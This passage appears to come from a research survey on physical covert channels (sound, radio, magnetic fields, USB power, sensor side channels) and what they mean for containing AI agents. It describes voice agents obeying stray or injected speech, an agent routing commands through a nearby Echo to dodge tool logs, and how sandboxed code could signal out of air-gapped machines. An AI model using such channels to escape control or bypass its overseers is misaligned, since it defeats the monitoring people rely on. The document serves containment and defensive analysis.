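GibberLink showed that two ordinary devices with speakers and microphones already form a data link. This matters more for containment than a secret language would. An operator who records the sound can decode a known protocol, but one who reads only a transcript of the speech may miss the data.

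### When voice agents talk to each other

Most conversations between voice agents need no tones, because the agents can talk. Researchers now routinely use such conversations for testing. In *τ-Voice* (2026), an AI model instructed to sound like a real person plays a customer who phones a voice agent. Companies are also building agents to negotiate by phone. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares three such systems for a freight company, using recorded lines for the other side of the call.

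These agents are still unreliable at long tasks. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in 156 scenarios in areas such as banking, travel and healthcare, and the best agent succeeded on the first attempt only 49% of the time. An agent that tried to do complicated work by talking to another agent would often fail. This result offers little reassurance about short commands, such as turning off a light, because they take only one sentence.

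A more basic weakness is that a voice agent often cannot tell whether speech is meant for it. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes a card game in which ChatGPT's voice mode was teaching a beginner the rules. When the beginner asked the other players a question, one of them mouthed and gestured the answer so that ChatGPT would not pick it up. A television or another agent will not make that adjustment.

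*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, distinguishes three things that hearing a sentence does not establish: who said it, whom they were addressing, and whether they had the authority to give the instruction. An Echo gets all three wrong when it obeys a command played through its own speaker.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) measured how often newer agents make this mistake. The study played malicious instructions to 11 agents while a user was speaking and recorded which tools the agents tried to use in a sandbox. The instructions succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The paper's defence, which separates the voices and checks them for consistency, did better than warnings in the agent's prompt. But it raised more false alarms when many people were talking, which is when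 an agent most needs to know who is speaking.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) includes three sets of instructions intended to protect a home robot from stray speech. They would probably not work equally well against another machine:

- Ignoring all commands that arrive as sound would stop the other machine, but the owner could no longer control the robot by voice and it would ignore a shouted warning.
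- Acting only on the registered owner's voice depends on reliable voice recognition. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (2024) found that Alexa could still process commands synthesised from limited recordings of a user, even with skills that compare the voice with those of authorised users.
- Waiting for three consistent safety commands within five seconds filters out transcription errors, but a loudspeaker can repeat itself as easily as a person can.

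### What developers say about limiting voice output

The published limits on voice models mostly concern impersonation and harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for a model released in 2024, lists unauthorised voice generation among the risks OpenAI evaluated. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the card, OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and used a classifier to check its output as it spoke.

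This kind of check could limit an agent's ability to imitate its owner, and it might also flag tones that sound nothing like the approved voice. It would not flag "Alexa, turn off the lights" spoken in the approved voice. The words are harmless in most conversations, and the risk comes from a nearby Echo, which the classifier has no information about.

The GPT-Live models became the default for voice in ChatGPT in 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI updated its post announcing the models to mention work on making its generated content easier to identify. An audio watermark could in principle let an assistant recognise an AI voice and refuse its commands, but the assistant's maker would have to build in a check for the watermark, and disabled users who rely on synthetic speech would need an exception.

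The developer documentation in OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* notes that GPT-Live delegates its use of tools to a backend agent. This backend is a convenient place for the operator to control tool use, but it can block only the requests that pass through it.

### Tools that belong to the device next to it

A voice agent with a speaker but no access to the lights can ask an Echo in the same room to switch them on, if the Echo controls them. Because the request is spoken, it bypasses the backend that could refuse it and leaves no entry in the agent's tool log. Security engineers would call the Echo a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

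In the published cases, people arranged the exchange. Esposito and colleagues chose the commands their Echo obeyed, and Starkov and Pidkuiko told their agents when to switch to tones. Neither case is evidence that an agent would look for such a route by itself. Both show that the receiving device doesn't have to be modified or secretly operated by anyone, because it is working as intended. Alexa can require a PIN for sensitive actions, but the owner has to say it aloud, where any other microphone in the room can pick it up. Taking a tool away from an agent therefore does not prevent the agent from using it while a device that has the tool can still hear the agent.

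## Sound as a way out of isolated computers

A computer can send data to a nearby phone, watch or laptop as sound that people in the room cannot hear or do not notice. Researchers have studied this channel mainly as a way to steal data from air-gapped computers. The receiving device runs a program written to pick up the signal, unlike an Echo, which responds to commands in any voice it hears in normal use.

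*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) describes a typical attack. The attacker first gets malicious software onto the isolated computer, for example through an infected USB drive, a tampered product or an insider. The attacker also infects a device that an employee or visitor carries into the room. The computer then sends a password or a record of keystrokes as sound, and the device picks up the sound and forwards the data over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

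The experiments test only the middle step, sending data across the room. Hanspach and Goetz (2014), in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*, acknowledge that they did not address how to infect a computer, and point out that every covert channel has this problem. The omission matters a lot for a thief, because anyone who can get software onto an isolated machine may have an easier way to get data out, such as the USB drive that brought the software in. It matters less for AI containment, because the operator has deliberately put the agent on the machine and may let it run its own programs. The agent would still need a receiver listening for its signal.

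### A network of laptops

Michael Hanspach and Michael Goetz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, first described their acoustic network in 2013. They adapted software for sending messages by sound through seawater, which absorbs radio waves, and installed it on five ordinary business laptops with built-in speakers and microphones.

Two laptops facing each other in a corridor exchanged data at about 20 bits per second over 19.7 m using near-ultrasound. When the researchers moved the whole signal above 20 kHz, observers could not hear it, but the range fell to 8.2 m, partly because the laptops' sound hardware is weaker at those frequencies. The paper's conclusion gives only the longer distance, though 8.2 m is the safer figure for a signal that nobody in the room should notice.

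The laptops could also relay messages, so no single link had to cover the whole distance. In a mixed office and laboratory, the researchers placed the five machines 2.8 to 6.2 m from their neighbours. A packet of up to 11 characters took about 6 seconds per link, or 18 seconds over three links. At eight bits per character, each link carried about 15 bits of text a second. Addresses and error checks used the rest of its capacity. In one demonstration, the network relayed text typed on one laptop to another, which sent it out by email.

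Every packet arrived, although some had to be resent automatically up to three times. Conversation had little effect because the receiving software filtered out lower frequencies. Obstacles were a bigger problem. Each laptop needed a clear line of sight to a neighbour because reflections from walls and doors were not enough. People walking through the room also disrupted the links.

This signal's frequency is too high for a voice model's usual audio stream, so an agent would need direct access to the sound card to send it.

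### A smartwatch as the receiver

SmartAttack uses a smartwatch as the receiver. A watch goes wherever its wearer goes and may attract less attention than a phone. Guri played near-ultrasound through loudspeakers with built-in amplifiers, loudspeakers with a separate amplifier, and a laptop's own speakers. The watch ran Wear OS, Google's operating system for watches. Guri does not name the model, which makes the results harder to check because microphones differ so much.

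Guri's main result is a range of more than 6 m and a rate of up to 50 bits per second, but the reliable range depends on the rate. With the laptop as the sender, the watch made no errors at 5 bits per second at any distance from 1 to 9 m. At 20 bits per second it got at most about 4% of the bits wrong. At 50 bits per second the error rate was zero from 2 to 4 m and 12.5% at 6 m. The watch lost the message entirely at 8 m but made no errors at 9 m. At the 6 m error rate, an eight-character password of 64 bits would arrive with about eight wrong bits without error correction.

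Allowing for rounding, every error rate in Guri's tables is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, so each test probably sent only 24 bits. A link that gets one bit in ten wrong would still deliver 24 correct bits about 8% of the time, so a measured error rate of zero is weak evidence of a reliable link. Guri suggests that reflections helped the signal at 9 m, but in tests this short, a single missed message at 8 m would produce the same pattern.

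The results at 50 bits per second need particular caution because the laptop and the separately amplified loudspeakers have the same error rates at all nine distances, which is unlikely for such different equipment.

#### How the watch is worn

Guri recorded the signal with the watch at eight angles to the computer. The angle made a large difference, but the paper is inconsistent about which is best. Guri reports the strongest reception between 180 and 225 degrees in one passage but recommends about 90 degrees in another. Reception was poor at 0 and 270 degrees. The paper gives the signal's strength at each angle but not the error rate, so the effect on a real message is unclear.

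The wearer's body can also block the sound. In a worked example, Guri assumes that a sleeve or wrist partly in the way leaves a tenth of the signal's power, and that the wearer's torso leaves a thousandth or less. Guri did not measure these losses, but they fit Hanspach and Goetz's experience with people walking through their network. The range of a watch on a moving arm is therefore probably shorter than the published distances.

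Typing is less of an obstacle. Guri recorded a transmission while someone typed on a mechanical keyboard, and the keystrokes barely interfered because most of their noise is at lower frequencies than the signal.

### Computers without microphones or speakers

Some organisations remove the audio hardware from sensitive computers to create an "audio gap". Removing only the microphones is not enough, because a speaker can also work in reverse. Incoming sound moves its membrane and produces a small voltage. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2018) used this effect in *MOSQUITO* to pass data between computers that had no microphones. The maximum distance was 9 m between speakers and 3 m between headphones. An operator who wants an isolated machine to speak without being able to receive sound therefore cannot assume that its speaker only produces sound.

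Even without speakers, a computer has parts that make noise as they work. *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) sent data with a cooling fan, whose sound changes with its speed. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, 2020) used the power supply, which contains parts that vibrate slightly as the processor draws more or less power. *PIXHELL* (Guri, 2025) used an LCD screen, whose electronics vibrate as the picture changes. All three studies used a smartphone as the receiver.

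| Study | Part that makes the sound | Distance and rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fansmitter | Cooling fan | 15 bits per minute at 1 m; 10 bits per minute at 4 m and 8 m |
| POWER-SUPPLaY | Power supply | 50 bits per second at 1 m, with 10% errors; 10 bits per second at 2.4 m, with 5% errors; 5 bits per second at 6 m, with 1.2% errors |
| PIXHELL | LCD screen | 5 to 20 bits per second in tests up to 2.5 m, with no error rates; estimated limit of 4.5 m |

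The abstracts of two of these papers make the channels look better than the measurements do. Fansmitter's abstract gives a range of up to 8 m and a rate of up to 900 bits an hour, but the fan reached that rate only at 1 m. POWER-SUPPLaY's abstract gives 50 bits per second at 5 m, while its conclusion gives a distance of 2.5 m. In the error tests, 50 bits per second worked only up to 1 m. The tests at 5 and 6 m ran at 5 bits per second, on a desktop computer missing from the paper's list of test machines.

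The evidence also varies in quality. For POWER-SUPPLaY, Guri sent random bits and repeated the tests three times. The Fansmitter rates come from one desktop computer that sent eight alternating ones and zeros at each distance, a much easier pattern to recognise than real data. For PIXHELL, Guri measured only the signal's strength relative to the background noise. With one Dell screen, the signal's peak power fell from about 180 times the noise at 0.5 m to about four times at 5 m.

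#### Which parts a sandbox can control

Of the three methods, the one using the power supply is the hardest to block in a sandboxed agent. Guri's program ran as an ordinary user process without access to sound hardware. An operator can deny an agent the sound card, but not the processor. Controlling a fan usually requires a special driver or a change in the computer's basic settings, which a sandbox can block. The screen method requires control of what the display shows, so it doesn't work on a machine without a screen.

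The results for servers are more reassuring. Guri compared six machines from 20 cm away. A small desktop produced a signal 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as the background noise, while a server's signal was only 10 to 100 times as strong as the noise. Guri left the server out of the data tests, so those tests provide no direct evidence about the machines that run most large AI models. A Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer of the kind hobbyists build into robots, sent 40 bits per second over 1 m with 3% errors.

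#### Whether people would notice

Fan noise is well within the range of human hearing. Guri and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid notice by waiting until the room is empty or by changing the noise only slightly. Waiting for an empty room requires a receiver that stays there, which rules out a phone or watch that leaves with its owner.

The screen method displays a visible pattern. Dimming the pattern can make it almost imperceptible, but in Guri's test this cut the signal from about 190 times the background noise to about three times. Anyone using the method would have to trade range against the risk that someone sees the screen.

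### One laboratory and many channels

Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, is an author of every study in this section except Hanspach and Goetz's. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys the wider research programme, which also covers light, heat, vibration, power lines, and radio and magnetic leakage. The acoustic part includes processor fans, graphics-card fans, hard disks and CD drives. The survey is a useful catalogue of parts that can leak data, but it does not retest the published ranges.

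Other groups have built similar channels. The survey describes one, published by Briseno and colleagues in 2022, that used the mechanical noise of inkjet printers to send data up to 4 m at a low rate. In SmartAttack, Guri lists earlier ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic links from at least four other groups. Together with the Fraunhofer network, these links are good evidence that ordinary computers can exchange data through speakers and microphones. They are separate demonstrations, not repeats of the same tests, so they support the principle more strongly than they support Guri's exact figures. The evidence for computers without speakers depends much more on one laboratory.

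Test conditions also favour the sender. The researchers controlled both devices, knew when a transmission would start and could choose where to put the receiver. A real receiver might be in a bag, behind a person or in the next room. The Fansmitter tests did include background noise, however, because they took place in a computer laboratory with seven workstations, several network switches and the air conditioning running.

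### Defences and their costs

Removing the audio hardware is the simplest defence for a computer that never needs sound. It blocks channels that use speakers or microphones, but not those that use noise from fans, power supplies or screens. A voice assistant can't work without audio hardware, and Guri considers removing it impractical on a wide scale because people expect their computers to play sound.

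Filtering is a better compromise for a machine that has to talk. Hanspach and Goetz blocked frequencies above 18 kHz in the laptops' sound software, which stopped inaudible communication by any program that used that software. The filter would barely affect speech. They propose building it into a trusted component that handles all sound entering or leaving the machine. The same component could detect suspicious ultrasound and lower its pitch so that the user can hear it.

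Guri objects that malware with high privileges can bypass such defences. This is a serious weakness if an attacker controls the whole computer, but less serious if an agent is confined to a sandbox and the filter runs outside it. The filter would still let through audible data tones, such as those in the GibberLink demonstration, and would not affect sound that does not come from the sound card.

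Banning personal devices from the room works against every kind of sender because it removes the receiver. After SmartAttack, a ban on phones should also cover watches and other computers with microphones, and after MOSQUITO, it should include computers with speakers or headphones. Guri warns that such bans are hard to enforce, need continuous monitoring and can reduce productivity. A secure laboratory may accept these drawbacks, but a family with a home robot is unlikely to keep its phones out of the house.

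Monitoring the room for ultrasound lets people keep their devices, but it produces false alarms because motion sensors, industrial machinery and some consumer electronics also emit ultrasound. A detector far from the sender may miss a weak signal, and an ultrasound detector would miss Fansmitter at any distance, because its signal is in the same low frequencies as ordinary fan noise.

To detect the power-supply method, monitoring software would have to look for suspicious changes in the processor's workload. Guri expects many false alarms, because many legitimate programs use the processor heavily, and says that tracing programs closely enough would slow them severely. An AI agent that runs code and processes data all day would make detection especially difficult.

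Masking noise can drown out a signal without anyone having to detect it. But ultrasonic noise may interfere with medical and industrial sensors, and the long-term effects of continuous exposure are uncertain. Masking the sound of fans and power supplies would require audible noise, which is hard to tolerate in a quiet office. Quieter fans reduce the sound but do not eliminate it. Soundproof cases and water cooling reduce it further, but Guri and colleagues consider them impractical for large numbers of computers.

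## Radio and magnetic leakage in both directions

A silent computer still emits radio waves. A current in a wire creates a magnetic field around it, and whenever the current changes, some energy escapes as an electromagnetic wave. The currents in a computer change billions of times a second, and its cables and circuit tracks act as small antennas. A computer cannot work without changing its currents, so engineers can weaken or enclose the emissions but not eliminate them.

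Memory is a strong source of radio emissions because its regular clock concentrates them near one frequency. As Guri explains in *AIR-FI* (2020), memory rated at 2,400 megahertz emits at around that frequency, in a band that Wi-Fi uses. Reading and writing data changes the strength of the emission, so a program can shape a radio signal without any radio hardware.

### From eavesdropping to TEMPEST

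According to a declassified US National Security Agency history, a Bell Telephone researcher noticed this leakage during the Second World War, when spikes appeared on an oscilloscope whenever an encryption machine elsewhere in the laboratory was working. The spikes revealed the message the machine was encrypting. TEMPEST grew out of the US government's efforts to stop such leaks, and most of the work stayed secret for decades.

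The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck brought the problem to public attention in 1985 by showing that an ordinary television receiver, with inexpensive additions, could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from the screen's radio emissions. This was a side channel, since nothing in the computer helped the eavesdropper. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson turned it into a covert channel with "Soft Tempest", in which a program controls the emissions by changing what the screen displays. An open-source program, Tempest for Eliza, followed in 2001. According to *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018), a simple radio nearby could pick up the program's transmissions.

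US and NATO standards limit emissions from equipment. They also divide secure sites into zones to keep sensitive computers away from possible receivers. A related rule, red/black separation, keeps equipment that handles unencrypted secrets ("red") apart from the rest ("black").

### Sending data from memory

In *BitJabber* (2020), Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used a desktop computer's memory to send 300,000 bits per second with just under 1% errors, with the antenna in the best position they could find close to the machine. They also sent 100,000 bits per second through a 15 cm concrete wall with less than 0.5% errors. At the higher rate, a one-gigabyte file would take about seven and a half hours and a one-terabyte file about ten months. The acoustic channels are thousands of times slower.

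In a follow-up, *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022) found that the wall hardly weakened the signal, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They got similar results over the same distance without the wall. Distance and the computer's case mattered more. One of their three computers could send 1,000 bits per second over 6 m with an error rate of about 0.1%, but they found no usable signal from the other two beyond 4 m. When they replaced a metal panel on one of those two with glass, they picked up strong emissions from more than 6 m away.

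*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) reports a much slower channel. Three desktop computers sent 1,000 bits per second over 3 m with 2% to 4% errors, and 100 bits per second over 7 m with no errors. At the higher rate, a 4,096-bit encryption key would take about four seconds to send. Like BitJabber, RAMBO needs a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its tuning and decoding in software.

AIR-FI instead tried to use receivers already in the room. A Wi-Fi adapter picked up 1 to 16 bits per second, compared with 100 for a software-defined radio. The best range was 8 m, but Guri first had to speed up the memory of the computer that achieved it to reach the Wi-Fi band, which a sandboxed program normally cannot do. Computers whose memory already ran at the right speed reached only 2 to 3 m. The attacker must also take over the receiving device at a low level, because Wi-Fi chips do not normally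 pass the necessary measurements to apps. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) removes that step with emissions that ordinary receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors, can pick up directly.

#### An independent test

Most of the evidence for speakerless acoustic channels came from Guri's laboratory, but other groups have tested radio emissions from computer memory. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt GSMem, a 2015 channel from Guri's group that uses these emissions. The original paper reported an error rate of 0.087% at 1,000 bits per second. On the first computer they tried, Zhan and colleagues measured 4.7% with the antenna close by and 38% through a wall. They suggest that their cheaper receiver and noisier surroundings explain the difference. Later tests on other computers gave error rates as low as zero at close range. Zhan and colleagues list GSMem's published range as 5.5 m, but they found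 it very hard to use beyond 1 m.

The principle is therefore well supported, but a published range is a poor guide to what a different receiver would achieve in a different room. RAMBO used the same receiver model as GSMem, so its figures may also depend on good equipment. Yu, Fu and colleagues object more broadly that most demonstrations take place in ideal radio conditions with nothing moving, which makes them weaker evidence about a real office.

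#### Detecting and blocking the signal

Software that looks for suspicious memory use produces false alarms for the same reason as software that looks for the power-supply channel. AI models would cause more false alarms because they consist largely of matrix calculations, which use memory heavily. Monitoring the radio spectrum doesn't require inspecting each program, but Guri expects it to produce false alarms too, because ordinary Wi-Fi devices transmit in the same band.

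Heavy work on the same computer can drown out the signal. In the AIR-FI tests, running calculations on six or eight processor cores weakened it substantially. The extra load slows the computer's real work, though, and a sender can wait until the machine is idle.

A Faraday cage is more dependable. Guri found that 1 mm of copper effectively blocked RAMBO's signal, but considers such enclosures too expensive for general use.

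### Why slow signals pass through metal

A radio wave that reaches a metal wall drives currents in the metal, and these currents produce fields that oppose the wave. The faster the field changes, the stronger the currents and the better the cancellation. A constant magnetic field drives no current, so a compass still works inside a Faraday cage.

Engineers describe the effect with the skin depth, the distance into the metal at which a field has fallen to about 37% of its strength at the surface:

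δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency, and μ is the magnetic permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. In copper, the skin depth is about 0.0013 mm at Wi-Fi frequencies and about 9 mm at 50 hertz. A 1 mm copper sheet is therefore hundreds of skin depths thick for RAMBO's signal but about a tenth of one for a 50 hertz magnetic field. Guri and colleagues calculated that more than half the strength of a field below 50 hertz gets through metal boxes with walls 0.5 to 3 mm thick.

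ODINI produces such fields by varying the processor's workload and so the current it draws. The published tests support less than the common summary that it sends 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage. At that rate, the sensor received the desktop's data without errors from 5 cm away, but 20% of the bits were wrong at 20 cm. At 1 m the usable rate was 1 bit per second, with error rates from zero to 20% depending on the computer. Guri and colleagues do not say that the computers were inside a cage during these data tests. In the cage test they describe, a sensor 1 m away detected a single steady tone at about three times the power of the background noise. This shows that the field gets out, but does not measure how much data a caged computer can send.

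The range is short because the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the strength. Ordinary radio waves travel further, but sending them efficiently at such low frequencies would take an antenna many kilometres long. The rate is low partly because the signal is at most 50 hertz wide and, by the Shannon–Hartley formula, capacity is proportional to bandwidth. A cage still helps a great deal because it blocks the channels that carry thousands of bits per second over several metres and leaves one that needs a sensor almost next to the machine.

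MAGNETO, a related method from Guri's group, uses a smartphone's magnetic sensor as the receiver. Zhan and colleagues list its limits as 5 bits per second and 12 cm. In a survey of these channels, Guri says both methods work on Faraday-shielded computers.

Blocking slowly changing magnetic fields requires alloys such as mu-metal, whose high permeability makes the skin depth much smaller. Rooms lined with several layers of such alloys are expensive and weigh several tons, so keeping sensors and phones away from the computer is usually more practical.

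### Signals through USB power

Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), in *SPECTER*, sent data by switching USB devices on and off. A phone charging from the computer received 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second by noting when charging started and stopped. With a Windows laptop, an observer could also read 1 bit per second from the light on a mouse. A 256-bit key would take about 20 minutes to send by phone and a little over four by mouse.

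The radio version is the least practical because the antenna had to touch the USB cable. Choi and colleagues correctly recovered a 48-bit message this way but did not measure an error rate.

SPECTER matters mainly because a monitor that checks only the data passing through a USB port would miss it. It is otherwise easier to stop than a memory channel. The sender needs administrator rights, and the switching can cause notifications or light up a phone's screen. None of the five accessory types worked with the researchers' Ubuntu desktop. Choi and colleagues suggest that operators log repeated changes to a device's power state and restrict personal phones near sensitive computers, but they tested neither measure.

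### Receiving radio without a radio

All these channels carry data out of the computer. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that radio can also carry data into small devices that have no radio receiver.

The effect resembles the one that lets microphones register ultrasound. Metal tracks on a circuit board pick up a radio wave, and the electronics distort it into a slower change in voltage that an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) can register. An ADC converts voltages into numbers, and most small control chips contain one to read sensors or check a battery.

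Staat and colleagues tested 14 devices. Eight were hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys and are sometimes sold as air-gapped. The others were a small drone, three development boards and two boards the researchers had designed. They switched a transmitter on and off 1 m away and checked whether the ADC readings changed. Every device responded to some frequencies between 300 and 1,000 megahertz, although some did so only weakly.

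The researchers worked under favourable conditions. They removed the devices' cases and replaced the wallets' locked chips with identical blank ones so that they could run their own software. The result is strong evidence that the physical effect is common in this family of chips, but it does not show that an attacker can get the necessary software onto a locked wallet.

#### Distances and rates

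The full data tests used one model of development board. At 1,000 bits per second, the board received about 12,000 bits without error from 3 m away. At 20 m, it got 781 of 12,565 bits wrong, or 6.2%. The researchers also recovered data with the board 5 m away behind a concrete wall.

The 20 m result required a 20-watt transmitter, about 200 times as powerful as a typical Wi-Fi router. At about 0.05 watts, the board received data from 1 m away with a 7.9% error rate. The abstract also gives a rate of 100,000 bits per second. Staat and colleagues found that alternating ones and zeros remained recognisable at that speed, but they did not use it to send a message.

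Even so, this was a large advance on an earlier experiment, which needed kilowatts of power to send 2.5 bits per second by disturbing a temperature sensor with radio. A laser aimed at a device's indicator light has carried 18,200 bits per second over 25 m, but it needs a clear line of sight.

Staat and colleagues compared six copies of the same board and found 55 hardware settings that picked up the signal on all six, so an attacker could practise on a device bought in a shop. Turning the board changed the strength of reception but did not prevent it. For one setting, the USB cable acted as the antenna, and reception stopped when the researchers unplugged it. Other settings worked on battery power with no cable attached.

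The board passed its ADC readings to another computer, which decoded the messages afterwards. Staat and colleagues expect that a device could do the decoding itself with moderate extra engineering. They also say that transferring the readings caused most of the remaining errors, so a self-contained receiver might make fewer errors than the board did in their test.

#### Countermeasures

A plastic case wrapped in aluminium foil stopped the reception the researchers could measure, and so did a purpose-built shielding box. The researchers warn that reliably shielding a real product is harder and needs systematic testing.

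A ground plane, a continuous layer of metal in the board that gives currents a short return path, also helps but is not enough by itself. The researchers built one custom board with a ground plane and one without. All 87 possible input paths to the ADC were sensitive to radio on the board without it, compared with 53 on the board with it. On the two paths they compared in detail, the signal-to-noise ratio was more than 100 times lower with the ground plane.

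Staat and colleagues also suggest monitoring or jamming the radio spectrum. Their most useful point for standards is that conventional TEMPEST tests measure only what a device emits. Good shielding blocks signals in both directions, but a device that passes an emissions test because it emits little can still be sensitive to signals from outside.

### When an isolated machine can receive

A machine that can only send cannot confirm that anyone has received its message. With an inbound channel, it could detect what failed to arrive and resend it. Staat and colleagues see no physical obstacle to two-way radio between isolated devices, but leave its demonstration to future work.

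Reception also lets someone outside change what an isolated machine does. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, went through several versions. An attacker with a radio link could deliver such updates without another infected USB drive or a second visit. The signal cannot infect a clean machine, because the machine must already be running software that listens for it.

For AI containment, the main problem is that overseers can no longer be certain what inputs the agent has received. An ADC that the agent can read could let in signals much as a microphone does, and a log of typed prompts would not show them. A message could also arrive after testing, so good behaviour during the tests would be weaker evidence of how the agent will behave later.

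### What these channels require

All of these channels need suitable software on the isolated machine, the right equipment within range and little effective shielding. The details differ:

| Channel | Access on the isolated machine | Equipment at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| BitJabber and RAMBO | Ordinary program | Software-defined radio within a few metres |
| AIR-FI | Ordinary program, if the memory already runs at a suitable speed | Software-defined radio or compromised Wi-Fi device |
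| ODINI | Ordinary program | Magnetic sensor within about 1 m |
| SPECTER | Administrator rights | Charging phone, view of a USB device, or antenna touching the cable |
| Talking to the Airgap | Low-level control of the chip and its ADC | Radio transmitter |

A hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, normally lacks most of this. It produces text and tool requests, while other software schedules its calculations and assigns them to chips. If its tools can only search documents or send messages, it has no direct control over memory traffic or processor load.

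An AI with a tool that runs code can use it to run the ordinary programs that BitJabber, RAMBO and ODINI need. A virtual machine, a simulated computer that providers often use as a sandbox, would not necessarily block the signal, because its programs still use real memory and processors. RAMBO kept its error rate below 1% inside a virtual machine, and ODINI's signal was as strong inside one as outside. But these tests used desktop computers, and Guri warns that other heavy work on the same machine may disrupt the signal, which makes a busy server shared by many customers a much less favourable place to send from.

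The sandboxed program would also normally have neither administrator rights over the server itself nor access to an ADC. Above all, a hosted model has no receiver nearby. Someone would have to place one within a few metres of the right server, inside a guarded building full of similar machines.

A model that runs on a robot or home device is less protected from its surroundings because visitors and neighbours can bring radio equipment close to it. Its hardware may leak less, since Zhan and colleagues expect most embedded systems to emit weaker signals than desktop computers. However, Staat and colleagues found unintended reception in devices of this kind. An agent could use this reception only if it could run low-level code on the control chip.

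## Robots whose sensors overhear and whose motors give information away

A secure laboratory can remove the speakers and microphones from a computer, but a robot can't work without its sensors and motors. Many sensors respond to things they weren't installed to measure. Sound is the most common example, because it shakes solid objects and a sensitive instrument can detect the vibration. The noise and timing of the motors can also reveal what the robot is doing.

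### Sensors that pick up speech

Phones and robots use gyroscopes to track how they are turning. The type in a phone contains a tiny vibrating mass, which nearby sound can disturb. In *Gyrophone*, Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly (2014) played spoken digits through loudspeakers close to a phone and tried to recognise them from the gyroscope's readings alone. Software trained on the same speaker's voice identified 65% of the words from a vocabulary of 11. With an unfamiliar speaker, it identified at most 26%, compared with 9% for guessing. At the time, any app on a phone could read the gyroscope without asking permission.

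The phone in *Gyrophone* supplied about 200 readings a second, so by Shannon's sampling theorem it could accurately capture only frequencies below 100 Hz. Most of what distinguishes one word from another lies above that limit, and the readings recorded it only in distorted form, as lower frequencies. Anand and Saxena (2018) tested the threat more widely in *Speechless* and found that speech affected a phone's motion sensors only when it came from a loudspeaker on the same surface. People talking nearby had no noticeable effect. *Gyrophone* is therefore good evidence that a gyroscope can pick up speech from a loudspeaker on the same table, but not that it can overhear a conversation.

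Robot vacuum cleaners often have a lidar, which measures distances by bouncing a laser off the surroundings. Sound from a loudspeaker makes light objects such as a rubbish bin vibrate, and the vibration slightly changes the reflected light. In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (2020), Sami, Dai and colleagues introduced LidarPhone, an attack that used a vacuum's lidar to recognise spoken digits with about 91% accuracy and pieces of music with about 90%.

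Those figures depend on holding the laser still. A vacuum's lidar normally spins about five times a second, so it measures any one spot too rarely to record speech. With the laser fixed on one object, it took about 1,800 readings a second. An attacker would have to take over the vacuum's software to stop the rotation, and would then need a suitable object near the sound. The speech also came from loudspeakers, as it does in a computer call, not directly from a person.

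*Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025) extended the idea to the computer mouse in an attack called Mic-E-Mouse. An optical mouse tracks its own movement by repeatedly photographing the surface beneath it, and the best sensors are precise enough to detect the vibrations that speech causes in a desk. The raw data is poor because readings arrive at irregular intervals, the sensor responds unevenly to different frequencies, and it rounds small movements to whole steps. Filtering, partly with a neural network, improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 19 decibels, or about 80 times in power. Speech recognition was then roughly 42% to 61% accurate on two collections of recordings, under controlled conditions.

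A transcript that is about half wrong is of limited use to an eavesdropper, although it might reveal the subject of a conversation. The result matters more because it adds a channel to the inventory. An operator who removes every microphone from an isolated computer may still leave a USB device attached that can act as a crude one.

All three cases required someone to collect detailed readings and run special software on them. A robot's lidar can produce thousands of distance measurements a second, but the model controlling the robot may receive only a map of obstacles. Speech might be recoverable from the measurements, but hardly from the map. How much an AI agent could overhear through such a sensor therefore depends on how much the data is processed before the agent receives it, as well as on the permissions for the sensor.

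### Typing, screens and processors within earshot

A microphone can also reveal things that nobody says aloud. Keys on a keyboard sound slightly different from one another, partly because each strikes a different part of the case. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* (2005), Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar took a ten-minute recording of someone typing English text and recovered up to 96% of the characters. They had no labelled examples of that person's typing, so their software grouped similar sounds together and used the statistics of English to work out which key produced each group.

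*A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) describes a neural network that identified single keystrokes on a MacBook Pro from their sound. It was 95% accurate with recordings from a phone 17 cm away and 93% accurate with recordings from a Zoom call. At 95% accuracy per key, it would get a whole ten-character password right about 60% of the time if errors are independent. But the researchers trained and tested the network on the same laptop, with 36 keys pressed 25 times each. Fast typing on a keyboard it wasn't trained on would be harder to decode.

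Screens also make noise, and *PIXHELL* used that noise deliberately to send data. Genkin, Pattani and colleagues had already shown in *Synesthesia* (2018) that this kind of noise reveals ordinary screen content, even with no malware on the computer. They detected it with webcam microphones, a phone and a smart speaker near the screen, and with a parabolic microphone from up to 10 m away. During a video call, the sound could reveal which website the other person was looking at.

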